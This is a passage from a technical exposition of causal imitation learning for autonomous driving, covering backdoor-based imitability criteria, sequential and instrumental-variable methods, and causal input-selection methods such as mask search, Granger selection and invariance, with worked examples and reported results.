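in every structural causal model that fits the graph and the recordings. The left side is the distribution of outcomes when the learner drives, and the right side is the distribution when the expert drives. Since nobody recorded Y, neither side is known. An engineer can still prove that they are equal, and so know that the policy is as good as the expert without knowing how good either is.

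The test for imitability adapts the backdoor criterion. A set Z of inputs available to the learner satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if it blocks every path between the action X and Y that remains after all arrows leaving X are deleted. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation is possible for every model with that graph if and only if such a set exists. The policy is then π(x | z) = P(x | z), which is ordinary behaviour cloning using only the inputs in Z.

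A short calculation explains why this works. The learner's outcome distribution is

Σ P(z) π(x | z) P(y | do(x), z),

summed over x and z. Because Z blocks the backdoor paths, P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). Substituting P(x | z) for the policy turns the sum into P(y), the expert's own distribution. Given Z, whatever else moved the expert to act is unrelated to the outcome except through the action, so a random draw with the same frequencies does no harm.

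If the learner sees everything the expert responded to, and no hidden cause affects the action, the full set of the expert's inputs always satisfies the criterion. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* addresses this case when it argues that behaviour cloning needs only enough data.

Zhang and colleagues' introductory example falls outside that case. A policy must choose a car's acceleration from drone recordings of speeds and positions, but the human driver also watched the tail light of the car in front. If the light's state L affects both the action X and the outcome Y, the graph contains the path X ← L → Y, which no variable in the recordings can block. In the version with binary variables, the expert succeeds every time, while a policy that reproduces P(x | z) exactly succeeds half the time. If the light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, there would be no arrow from L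 to Y, and the speeds and positions would be enough.

### The highway example, path by path

The example that Zhang and colleagues tested has the structure of road B. The action X is the ego vehicle's speed, Z is the speed of the car in front, and W is whether a car on the left brakes. The tail light L and the weather U are hidden. Once the arrows out of X are gone, the outcome connects to the action by two kinds of path:

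- X ← Z → Y, because the front car's speed affects both the driver's choice and how safe that choice is
- X ← L → W ← U → Y, because the light affects both drivers, and the weather affects both the left driver and the outcome

| Inputs | Path through the front car's speed | Path through the left car | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Blocked | No |
| Z | Blocked | Blocked | Yes |
| W | Open | Open | No |
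| Z and W | Blocked | Open | No |

The left car's braking is a collider on the longer path, so that path stays blocked unless the policy takes the braking as an input. The usual practice of giving the network every available signal fails here because it includes the braking and so opens the path. A policy with no inputs also fails.

For the experiment, Zhang and colleagues used highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways. They trained generative adversarial networks to reproduce the expert's choice of speed. In such networks, one network produces samples and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The causal version received Z, and the naive version received Z and W. The distance between the learner's and the expert's outcome distributions was 0.0018 for the causal version and 0.2937 for the naive one, where 0 would be a perfect match.

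Much of the margin comes from how the researchers built the data. Only the two cars' speeds come from highD. The researchers drew the weather at random and defined the light, the left car's braking and the outcome by formulas, which they found through an automated search for the case in which the extra input does the most damage. In the resulting data, the light is on when the ego vehicle is not clearly slower than the car in front, whereas a real brake light would make drivers slow down. The experiment confirms the theorem and shows that neural networks can learn both policies, but it does not measure how often real traffic contains an input like W.

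A policy that matches the expert can still do worse than a simple rule. By the same formulas, the constructed expert gets a good outcome about 47% of the time, while a car that always drove clearly slower than the one in front would get one 62% of the time.

### When no admissible set exists

The most direct remedy is to record more variables, for example with a camera that can see tail lights. Without a new sensor, an engineer may still be able to use the recorded probabilities, which the graphical test ignores. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, meaning a recorded variable S through which the action has all its influence on the outcome. If the effect of each action on S can be computed, the learner can choose a policy that reproduces the recorded distribution of S, and the distribution of the outcome will then match too.

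Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers choose a short or long following distance. The choice determines the actual gap, the gap affects whether the driver has to brake hard, and hard braking is all that matters for the outcome. How alert the driver is affects both the choice and the braking, and nobody recorded it. The front-door formula, another of Pearl's results, can still recover the effect of the choice:

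P(s | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x' P(s | x', w) P(x').

Here w is the gap. The formula combines the effect of the choice on the gap, which alertness does not confound, with the effect of the gap on braking when the choice is held fixed. Suppose the formula gives hard braking on 10% of trips at a short distance and 2% at a long one, while the recordings show 6% overall. A policy that keeps a short distance on half its trips then matches the expert, since 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. If the recorded drivers kept a short distance on 70% of trips, a policy that copied this share would brake hard on 7.6%. The recorded drivers braked hard less often because the alert ones chose the short distance.

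Such a solution does not always exist, because the required share may be below 0 or above 1. Zhang and colleagues found a solution in about half of 100,000 randomly generated binary models of this shape. They call the combination of a surrogate and a suitable class of policies an "imitation instrument", which is unrelated to the instrumental variables used in econometrics.

Instrumental variables deal with hidden noise that affected both the expert's action and an input. Suppose gusts of wind last several seconds and disturb the driver's steering. An earlier part of the gust has already pushed the car sideways, so its offset from the lane centre correlates with the current disturbance. Write the steering as A = βX + e, where X is the offset and e the disturbance. An ordinary regression of A on X estimates

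β + Cov(X, e) / Var(X).

If β is −0.5, the variance is 10 and the covariance is 2, the estimate is −0.3, and a policy built on it corrects 40% too weakly. An instrument I can remove this bias. It is a variable related to the offset X but not otherwise connected with the current steering A, such as the car's position before the gust began. Cov(I, A) / Cov(I, X) then gives β.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, review work that applies this idea to imitation. In 2022 Swamy and colleagues applied it to noise that persists across an expert's actions, with two algorithms called DoubIL and ResiduIL. In 2025 Shao and colleagues proposed a framework that covers both hidden causes the expert can see and ones the expert cannot. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, also from 2025, uses instruments for sequences of decisions. None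 of these methods needs a full causal graph, but they typically assume that the noise adds to the action or that its influence ends within a limited time. These assumptions are still causal knowledge, because if the gust began before the engineer took the earlier position, the instrument correlates with the noise and the bias returns.

### Sequences of actions

A driver makes many decisions per trip, and each one changes what the next can depend on. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, introduce this sequential problem with a car horn. A human driver hears horns from cars behind and to the side, but the training data contain only video. In their binary example, the horn depends on the cars in front, behind and to the side, and the driver obeys it. A learner whose cameras cover all three directions can work out whether the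 horn would have sounded and match the driver perfectly. Without side cameras, every policy succeeds only half the time, against 100% for the driver. The learner needs a set of inputs that makes up for the missing one, and that set may include things the expert never looked at.

Kumor and colleagues use two hidden coin flips to show that an older sequential version of the backdoor criterion is too weak when there are several actions. The expert sets the first action equal to the first coin. A camera then shows whether the two coins differ, and the expert's second action copies that signal. The outcome is good if the two actions differ when the second coin is 1 and match when it is 0. The expert always succeeds, but the learner cannot see the first coin, so it has to guess and succeeds half the time. The older criterion wrongly treats the expert as imitable because it conditions on the expert's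 first action, which carries information about the first coin, even though the learner's own first action does not. The same confusion between an observed and a chosen action produced self-delusion in the box with the frog.

The sequential π-backdoor criterion removes the error by working backwards from the last action. For each action X_i, one replaces the arrows from the expert's inputs to every later action with arrows from the learner's chosen inputs, to show the graph as it will be once the learner is driving. X_i must then meet one of two conditions in this new graph.

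- Its input set Z_i blocks every path between X_i and Y after the removal of the arrows that leave X_i.
- X_i no longer has any influence on Y, because no chain of forward arrows connects them.

If every action passes, cloning P(x_i | z_i) at each step matches the expert. Kumor and colleagues also prove that if no choice of sets passes, no policy can guarantee a match. Their algorithm finds suitable sets, if any exist, in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

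The second condition allows a later action to make up for an earlier one that the learner cannot imitate. Suppose the expert hears a siren and slows down, then sees the ambulance and decides whether to stop. A learner without a microphone cannot reproduce the first decision. But if slowing early affects the outcome only by influencing the decision to stop, the learner can cancel its earlier mistake by basing that decision only on the visible ambulance. If it based the decision on its own speed, the earlier mistake would still affect whether it stops.

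Kumor and colleagues compared four ways of choosing inputs on four small graphs, with 10,000 random models for each. The table gives the average gap between the learner's and the expert's expected outcome.

| Graph | Sequential criterion | Single-action criterion | Only the expert's visible inputs | All visible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visible variable misleads | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
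| A variable the expert ignored is needed | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| The second action can repair the first | 0.04% | Reports "not imitable" | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| No policy can guarantee a match | Reports "not imitable" | Reports "not imitable" | 0.19% | 0.19% |

The first two rows show that neither obvious shortcut is reliable, since using every input fails in one graph and using only the inputs the expert used fails in the other. The gaps are small because a wrong input seldom does much harm in a randomly drawn model. In a further test, the team altered highD data to fit an adversarial model. The sequential criterion then came close to the expert's outcome, but the two shortcuts did not.

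### A causal template for driving

*Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) proposes one graph template that repeats at every time step, which avoids the work of drawing a new graph for every manoeuvre. The template has four hidden variables: other cars' lights, the slipperiness of the road, other road users' actions, and the driver's skill. It also has an arrow from each of the driver's actions to the next.

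In this template a policy that sees only the current state S_t fails even though the state includes the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. The previous action affects the current state, and so does the slippery road, which also affects the outcome R_t:

A_t ← A_{t−1} → S_t ← slipperiness → R_t

The state is a collider on this path, and using it as an input opens the path. Adding the previous action blocks the path again but opens another, because the previous action is a collider between the driver's skill and the previous state. The learner therefore also needs the previous state, which gives Ruan and Di's adjustment set {S_t, A_{t−1}, S_{t−1}}.

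In their binary example, a policy that uses only the current state succeeds half the time, while one that uses the full set succeeds every time after the first step. The full set helps because the state after an action depends on both the action and the grip, so a learner that knows what it did and where it ended up can work out how slippery the road is. Working through the formulas shows that the expert in this example repeats the previous action at every step.

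This is nearly the reverse of the lesson from ChauffeurNet and the dashboard light, where past motion was the shortcut to remove. The difference is the arrow from the previous action to the next. The policy needs the last action if drivers act partly on it or if it helps the policy infer the grip, but the last action is only a trace if it correlates with the next because the scene changes slowly. The recorded correlation can look the same in both cases, so an engineer who puts the arrow in the wrong place gets the wrong list of inputs.

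Ruan and Di train the policy adversarially against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator receives the adjustment set and the action and learns to distinguish the learner's driving from the expert's, while the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. Because the learner acts during training, it also encounters states that its own errors produce. Ruan and Di report that this procedure significantly outperformed imitation without the causal inputs on a synthetic car-following dataset and a real highway dataset. The true reward is unknown for the real data, so nobody can directly verify the theorem's guarantee that the learner's outcomes match the driver's.

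Later work by the same group placed adversarial training in a more general setting, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and trains a policy to earn it. Tagor and colleagues describe two steps. A method from 2023, which they call Causal GAIL (GAIL stands for Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), restricts both the policy and the discriminator D to the admissible inputs z_t:

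min_π max_D E[log D(z_t, x_t)] + E_π[log(1 − D(z_t, x_t))].

The first average is taken over the expert's data and the second over the learner's own driving. A 2024 method handles cases where the data give only bounds on a policy's performance. With some prior knowledge of the reward, it can find a policy that beats the expert, whereas using an adjustment set alone is only meant to match the expert.

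### Longer tasks and a sliding window

By 2026 these methods still worked only on short tasks with few variables. One obstacle was the adjustment set itself, which can grow with every time step. When Tagor and colleagues computed exact sets for a task of 2,000 steps, it took 4.1 hours. They therefore compute the sets for a short window of k steps and slide the window along the task, which takes a few seconds. This is correct under two assumptions:

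- Every variable that directly influences the current step, or is linked to it by hidden causes, lies within the last k steps.
- The functions that govern the system are the same at every step, so that the sets found for one window apply to all others.

Both assumptions are reasonable for a simulated robot, whose next position depends on its current one and on the forces acting on it. The first is harder to justify for driving. In Ruan and Di's template, the driver's skill is a hidden cause of every action throughout the trip, so no short window contains it. Tagor and colleagues say that persistent hidden goals and the intentions of other agents would violate this assumption.

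They tested the method on simulated ants and humanoids that walk through mazes, so the results are not about driving. In the ant mazes, a hidden wind pushes the robot and also deflects a compass. The expert knows which way the robot faces, but the learner has only the compass. The compass is a collider on the path

action ← orientation → compass ← wind → outcome,

so the causal methods leave it out. In the humanoid mazes, tremors and a vibration sensor take the place of the wind and compass. The hidden orientation means that the full condition for imitability does not hold even after this step. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee of a perfect match, and Tagor and colleagues rely on the remaining inputs to approximate the expert.

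Besides causal versions of behaviour cloning and GAIL, they introduced causal versions of two newer algorithms. SQIL gives the learner a reward of 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for its own. IQ-Learn directly estimates the long-term value of actions so that the implied reward fits the expert's behaviour. Both can pass information back from the end of a long task to its beginning. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the goal after the distribution of wind or tremors changed.

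| Task | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best non-causal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The difference is large in the ant mazes but mostly disappears in the large humanoid maze, where the best causal methods reached 8.0% (standard error 2.7 points) and plain behaviour cloning reached 5.0% (standard error 2.2 points). Even the expert rarely succeeded there, because the tremors are hidden from it too. The columns for causal cloning and causal GAIL also show that correct inputs are not enough. On the large ant maze, causal cloning first follows the expert's route, then drifts into places the demonstrations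 do not cover and cannot return.

While the wind had the same distribution as in the demonstrations, the causal and non-causal versions of GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned similar returns. The versions with the compass sometimes did better, because the compass helps to predict the expert under those conditions. Their returns collapsed only when the wind changed. A developer who tests a policy only under the conditions of the demonstrations would therefore have no warning of the collapse and might prefer the worse policy.

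The harm a misleading input does depends on how misleading it is. When Tagor and colleagues reduced the compass deflection to 15% of its original strength, GAIL with the compass reached the goal of the medium ant maze in 80.5% of runs, compared with 76.6% for the causal version. SQIL reached it in 80.2% of runs with the compass and 86.5% without it. At 50% strength, SQIL with the compass never reached the goal. Leaving out a variable thus gives up real information in exchange for stability, which can be a bad trade if conditions barely change.

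The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the compass, because the causal versions also receive a short history of states and actions that the others lack. The causal methods did much worse with a history window of zero steps. The similar returns during training suggest that the compass explains most of the final gap, but a version with both the history and the compass would have tested this directly.

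Tagor and colleagues also prove that reweighting the demonstrations cannot fix the problem. They use a one-decision task in which every combination of inputs appears in the data. For each combination, the policy with the lowest error picks the expert's most frequent action. Giving some combinations more weight than others doesn't change that choice, so every such method returns the same compass-following policy. The kind of correction that ALICE makes therefore cannot remove a bias within each situation, though it could help the stationary car at the red light because the policy there had to trade off errors between situations.

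The first limitation that Tagor and colleagues list is that somebody has to supply the graph. A missing arrow from a hidden cause to the action can lead to a wrong adjustment set. They also mention the bounded reach of hidden causes, the failure to use reward information, and the new algorithms' sensitivity to poor demonstrations, which shows in the large humanoid maze.

### Matching the expert and coping with change

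The maze results concern a changed environment, whereas the imitability theorems guarantee that the learner matches the expert in the environment that produced the data. A small example from Tagor and colleagues shows the difference. A robot chooses between an exposed route, which works only when there is no wind, and a sheltered one, which works 75% of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one on two thirds of runs. The learner cannot see which way it faces and has a compass that the wind disturbs.

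| Policy | Wind on 25% of runs, as in the data | Wind on 75% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Copies the expert's frequencies without the compass | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Copies the expert's frequencies given the compass | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Always takes the sheltered route | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The adjusted policy in the second row matches the expert in both columns, as intended. But the expert gets worse when the wind picks up, and so does the policy. Keeping performance at 75% requires knowledge of the routes, which imitation can't provide.

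The match in the right-hand column also depends on the wind having no influence, in the example, on which way the expert faces. If the robot instead moved to a calm site where the expert faced the exposed route on two thirds of runs, the expert would succeed on 92% of runs. The copied policy would still take the sheltered route on two thirds of runs and would succeed on 83%. The graph and the adjustment set would still be valid, but the frequencies learned at the old site would no longer match the expert's.

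A guarantee for the new site therefore needs a further assumption, that P(x | z) is the same in both places. Such assumptions belong to Bareinboim and Pearl's theory of transportability, which is used to decide when a causal result from one population holds in another. The engineer marks on the graph each variable whose function or background distribution may differ between the places, and checks which learned quantities those differences would not affect. For a driving policy, more rain in the new town may not change P(x | z) if rain is among the inputs, but more frost will change it if drivers respond to frost that the sensors do not record.

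The same reasoning is needed when the demonstrator and the learner perceive the scene through different sensors. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-Shift* (Etesami and Geiger, 2020) studies this case. Ruan and Di note that the paper assumes linear relationships among the variables, and Kumor and colleagues note that it covers only a single action.

A linear example with invented numbers shows what such a transfer requires. Drivers brake 0.1 m/s² harder for each metre by which the gap ahead shrinks. The gap has a variance of 100 m² across the recordings, and the drone that measures it adds random error with a variance of 25 m². A regression of braking on the measured gap finds a slope of 0.1 × 100/125 = 0.08. That slope is right for a car with an equally noisy sensor, but a car with an accurate lidar would brake too gently. When the gap is 20 metres shorter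 than average, it would add 1.6 m/s² of braking where the human drivers add 2.0. An engineer who knows the variance of the drone's error can divide 0.08 by 100/125 to recover the correct slope. The engineer cannot work out that variance from the recorded gaps and braking, because drivers with a true slope of 0.08, filmed by a perfect drone, could have produced the same regression line.

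## Finding the causal graph through interventions

In the drone example, we can distinguish road A from road B by running trial drives, but not by collecting more recordings. Copying the expert's response to the left car, instead of ignoring that car, raises the share of good outcomes from 50% to 75% on road A and lowers it from 50% to 33% on road B. After 100 drives with each policy, the measured difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the trials would very probably show whether the left car should be an input to the policy, even if nobody knew about the hidden light or the wet road.

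The strongest argument for discovering the graph instead of requiring it in advance is that the engineer needs only a list of candidate inputs and some feedback, either a score for each drive or an expert's answers to questions. The need for feedback is still a real requirement, because trial drives are useless unless somebody scores them, whereas the theory of imitability allows for an outcome that nobody measures. If no combination of inputs makes up for a hidden cause, the trials will find the best policy available, but it may still be worse than the expert.

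### One network for every mask

de Haan and colleagues reduce discovery to one yes-or-no question per input: does it influence the expert's action? With n inputs there are 2^n possible sets of answers. Each set is a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros in which a 1 stands for an arrow from that input to the action.

Thirty inputs give over a billion masks, too many to train a policy for each. de Haan and colleagues therefore train one network to cover them all. For each training example, the program draws a mask at random, sets the excluded inputs to zero, and gives the network both the masked inputs and the mask:

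π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]).

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Without the mask as an input, the network could not distinguish a speed of zero from a hidden speed. Training minimises the usual cloning error, averaged over random masks. Afterwards, the engineer can pick any mask and get a policy that uses only the inputs it leaves visible, without retraining. The dropout in ChauffeurNet also hides inputs at random during training, but the finished policy drives with every input available.

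The next step is to search for the right mask. If an expert is available, the search works as follows:

1. The network drives with randomly chosen masks, and the program records the states it reaches.
2. The program measures how much the policies for different masks disagree in each state.
3. The expert gives the correct action for the states with the most disagreement.
4. The program scores masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers.

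Querying the expert in states where the policies choose different actions reduces the number of queries needed. On a clear motorway, all the policies may choose the same action, so the expert's answer would rule out none of them. A state where the learner has just braked for no reason is more useful, because the dashboard light is on but the road is clear. Policies that rely on the light will keep braking, and the expert's answer not to brake will rule them out.

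If no expert is available, the program picks a mask, lets the policy drive with it for a whole episode, and records the total reward, called the return. It then repeats this with other masks. The method does not require identifying which moments of the drive earned the reward.

Either way, the program can try only a tiny fraction of the masks. de Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each input makes a separate contribution to the score:

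score(G) ≈ b + w_1 G_1 + … + w_n G_n.

This is called a linear energy model. After each trial, a linear regression updates the weights. The next mask includes input i with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w_i/τ)), where the temperature τ controls how often the program tries inputs that look unhelpful. At the end, the program keeps the inputs with positive weights. For 30 inputs, it estimates 31 numbers instead of comparing about a billion masks. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* criticises the method because its complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables. The linear model avoids most of that growth, but it can pick the wrong mask.

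### A search with three inputs

Suppose a policy can use three inputs: whether a pedestrian is in the road, the gap to the lead car, and the dashboard brake light. The table gives invented average returns, out of 100, for all eight masks on two streets.

| Inputs used | Quiet street | Busy street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Pedestrian | 60 | 60 |
| Gap | 50 | 5 |
| Pedestrian and gap | 90 | 90 |
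| Light | 20 | 20 |
| Pedestrian and light | 30 | 30 |
| Gap and light | 25 | 0 |
| All three | 35 | 35 |

If the program tries every mask equally often, the weight of an input is the average return with it minus the average return without it. On the quiet street, the pedestrian's weight is 53.75 − 31.25 = 22.5, the gap's is 50 − 35 = 15, and the light's is 27.5 − 57.5 = −30. The program keeps the pedestrian and the gap, which is the best mask.

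The busy street differs only in the two rows that use the gap without the pedestrian. A policy with no inputs drives very slowly and rarely hurts anyone. A policy that receives only the gap keeps up with the lead car and hits pedestrians who step out behind that car. The pedestrian's weight is now 40 and the light's is −25, but the gap's is 32.5 − 35 = −2.5. The program therefore drops the gap and gets a return of 60 instead of 90. The gap is valuable only in combination with the pedestrian, which a sum of separate contributions cannot represent.

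The actual algorithm may recover, because it tries promising masks more often. With τ = 10, these weights would include the pedestrian in 98% of the next trials, the light in 8% and the gap in 44%. Most new trials would then return 90 with the gap or 60 without it, so the gap's weight would rise above zero. With τ = 1, only about 8% of trials would include the gap, so recovery would take longer. An engineer could also guard against the mistake by finally testing every mask that differs from the chosen one in a single input. In this example, there are three such masks, and one returns 90.

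Selecting the mask by returns also keeps any input that improves the driving, even if the expert never used it. This may suit the engineer, but the mask is then a list of useful inputs rather than a causal graph of the expert's decisions.

### Results on control tasks and Atari games

de Haan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. The other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, they added the expert's previous action to the observation, either as a number or as a symbol on the screen, to play the part of the brake light.

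On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by returns found the correct mask within tens of episodes, and the resulting policy performed almost as well as one that had never received the previous action. GAIL, the adversarial method, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Dropout helped, but clearly less.

The search by expert queries also found the correct mask on both tasks, and it earned higher returns than DAgger with the same number of queries. To reach similar returns, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. GAIL, however, did better than the expert-query search on Hopper after 1,500 episodes. It also learned about equally well with and without the previous action among its inputs. GAIL seems to have avoided the shortcut without searching for causes because its learner acts throughout training, but it needed far more interaction.

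Masking single pixels would be meaningless, so for the Atari games a β-VAE first turned each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. A β-VAE is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, and its training encourages each number to capture a separate feature. The search by returns then matched the comparison policy on Pong and UpNDown and improved on plain cloning in Enduro, whereas dropout helped only in UpNDown. GAIL did no better than chance on any of the games. Expert queries also did not work on the Atari games, which de Haan and colleagues think is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the score.

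For Pong, they also checked what the mask had removed. They replaced the numbers marked as irrelevant with random values and reconstructed the screen. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the symbol for the previous action changed.

Both searches perform worse when the features are not separated. In another MountainCar test, de Haan and colleagues mixed the three inputs by a random rotation, so that each new input contained part of the position, the velocity and the previous action. The return fell from −137 to −145 for the search by returns, and from −140 to −165 for the search by expert queries. A mask can only keep or drop a whole input, so it cannot remove the previous action if every input contains some of it. For a car with cameras, the dashboard light and the pedestrian must therefore be represented by different numbers before the search begins.

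de Haan and colleagues did not test the method on driving. Enduro and UpNDown are racing games, but their evidence from realistic driving is Wang and colleagues' result with the past path, which illustrates the problem and not the remedy.

### Selecting causes in the CARLA simulator

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* applies a related idea to driving, but selects the causes from recordings instead of by intervention. In its model, CIM, an existing planner called the Deep Imitative Model (DIM) proposes a path through the static scene, and a separate network sets the speed along it.

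To choose the speed, the system first uses a β-VAE to compress a small drawing of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers. A statistical test then checks whether each number Granger-causes the ego vehicle's speed. One quantity Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the rest of the available information allows. Two of the 128 numbers passed. Varying one moved the cars in front and behind in the reconstructed drawing, and varying the other changed the number of cars in front. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of both numbers, and a controller accelerates or brakes to match the predicted speed.

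The demonstrations came from a rule-based driver in CARLA's Town01. The table shows what percentage of the 100 tasks in each town failed. Inertia means that the car hardly moved for at least 15 seconds before the time limit. RIP is a planner that combines several models to allow for uncertainty.

| Method | Town01, inertia | Town01, collision | Town02, inertia | Town02, collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
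| Constant speed | 0 | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| DIM | 40 | 25 | 30 | 44 |
| RIP | 42 | 35 | 43 | 40 |
| CIM with all 128 numbers | 4 | 18 | 4 | 38 |
| CIM with the two selected numbers | 6 | 14 | 7 | 31 |

CIM clearly did better than DIM and RIP, but little of the gain came from causal selection. The version that used all 128 numbers failed on 22% of tasks in Town01 and 42% in Town02, compared with 20% and 38% for the version that used two. Most of the improvement must come from the separate speed network and its focus on the surrounding vehicles. Selection mattered more when data were scarce. After further training on only 100 samples from Town03, which has roundabouts and five-lane junctions, the version that used two numbers failed on 29% of tasks, compared with 38% for the version that used all 128.

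Separate features were again essential. When an ordinary VAE replaced the β-VAE, the car got stuck on 77% of the Town01 tasks.

A Granger test identifies true causes only if the data include every variable that might influence the speed. Suppose nobody recorded the rain. Automatic wipers start with the first drops, and drivers slow down a minute later as the road gets wet. The wipers' past state then helps predict the speed, so the test would report them as a cause. Switching on the wipers by hand on a dry day would show that they don't affect the speed, but CIM includes no such step.

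*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* names two limits: at least one of the selected numbers mixes several features of the scene, and the causal part covers only interaction with other vehicles, not navigation. The drawing also leaves out traffic lights, on the grounds that in busy towns the ego vehicle usually has another car in front of it near a light. If the ego vehicle reaches a red light alone, the speed network has no input indicating that it should stop.

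### Choosing where the expert starts

A less invasive intervention is to choose the starting situation and let the expert do all the driving. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses such interventions to find misleading inputs without a reward, expert queries or a causal graph known in advance.

They begin each demonstration from a randomly chosen state. Across many demonstrations, they then test two things for each observed feature:

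- whether some part of the starting state is statistically related to the feature
- whether the same part of the state is also related to the expert's actions over the next few steps

If no part of the starting state passes both tests, the policy must ignore the feature.

Once a drive is under way, the dashboard light and the pedestrian are related through the car's history, as are most other things in the scene. At the start, the car has not yet braked, so the light cannot reflect earlier braking. If the engineer also places pedestrians at random, the light's initial setting is unrelated to them, and the light fails the first test. Without random placement, whatever determined the initial scene might also have determined the light's setting, so the light and the pedestrians could still be related.

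Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations, the procedure almost surely never removes a feature that influences the expert. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert follows the same rule at every step, reacts within a known number of steps, and ignores features that carry no information about the underlying state.

However, the procedure can keep a feature that does not influence the expert. For example, a pedestrian's shadow and the expert's braking both depend on where the pedestrian is. The shadow therefore passes both tests even if the expert looks only at the pedestrian, and a policy that learned to brake for shadows might fail on a cloudy day.

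The experiments covered two simulated control tasks. In CartPole, the policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and a coloured square in the image shows the expert's last action. In Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to a target, and the position of a red dot shows the last action. On both tasks, the automatic mask performed much better than plain behaviour cloning. It performed nearly as well as covering the square or dot by hand, though a gap remained on Reacher. Pfrommer and colleagues think the β-VAE probably did not separate the features well enough there.

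Choosing the starting states is the hard part for driving. The proof requires every possible state to have some chance of being selected, including one where the car is travelling at 50 km/h five metres behind a stationary lorry. An expert can demonstrate driving from such a state in a simulator but not on a street.

### Differences between towns as interventions

Variables sometimes change without anybody planning it. A second town may have different weather, road markings or cars, and each difference acts somewhat like an intervention on the driving scene. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen used such differences in a method called invariant prediction, which searches for inputs whose relation to the target stays the same in every environment. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applies invariance to imitation.

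As before, suppose drivers go slowly on 90% of wet approaches and 10% of dry ones. In the first town the wipers run only in the rain, so drivers go slowly on 90% of approaches with the wipers on. The second town is dusty, and drivers also use the wipers to clean the windscreen, so half of the approaches with the wipers on are dry. Drivers there go slowly on only 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of approaches with the wipers on. Only the relation between rain and speed is the same in both towns, so a method that looks for stable relations keeps the rain and drops the wipers.

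If the second town had no dust, the wipers would look as stable as the rain, and the method would keep both. In *DIGIC*, Chen, Liang and Lin (2024) make this objection with a similar example and add that data from several environments may be expensive or unavailable. They propose finding the causes from recordings of a single environment.

DIGIC checks which inputs remain related to the expert's action once all the other inputs are known. The inputs come before the action, so none of them can be its effect. If there are also no hidden common causes, an input that remains related to the action must be one of its direct causes. To find these inputs, DIGIC uses a neural network to add transformed versions of the variables, then inverts the covariance matrix of the enlarged set. A zero in the inverted matrix indicates that two variables are not directly related. DIGIC then trains the policy by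 behaviour cloning on the inputs directly related to the action.

Chen and colleagues tested DIGIC on six standard control tasks, none of which involved driving in traffic. They added two kinds of misleading input: a label for the environment, and copies of real inputs multiplied by a factor specific to the environment. When the environment changed, DIGIC generally did better than both behaviour cloning and de Haan and colleagues' method. It recognised the label as irrelevant in all six tasks, but it recognised only 6 of the 16 multiplied inputs as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues expected the multiplied inputs to be harder because they correlate strongly with the true causes. Missing them is a serious weakness for driving, where the shortcuts a policy is most likely to learn also correlate strongly with the true causes.

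DIGIC infers arrows from independences, so it has to assume faithfulness. Chen and colleagues call this assumption ubiquitous in practice and note that almost all models satisfy it in a mathematical sense. De Haan and colleagues take the opposite view for imitation data. They tested a different version of the approach on MountainCar, measuring how much information each input gave about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known.

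| Input | Information about the action, in bits | The same, given the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

All three inputs became nearly uninformative, which would suggest that none of them is a cause. This happened because the current position and velocity follow exactly from the previous step, so they add no information once that step is known. DIGIC does not condition on the previous step, but it has the same difficulty with any two inputs that determine each other. If the wipers copy the rain perfectly, then once the wipers are known, the rain gives no further information about speed, and vice versa. The recordings therefore cannot show whether drivers respond to the rain or to the wipers, but an intervention on the wipers can.

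### Learning a graph in a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a policy through trial and error to maximise a stated reward, and it does not need an expert. A graph learned this way describes how the world responds to actions, not why a driver acted.

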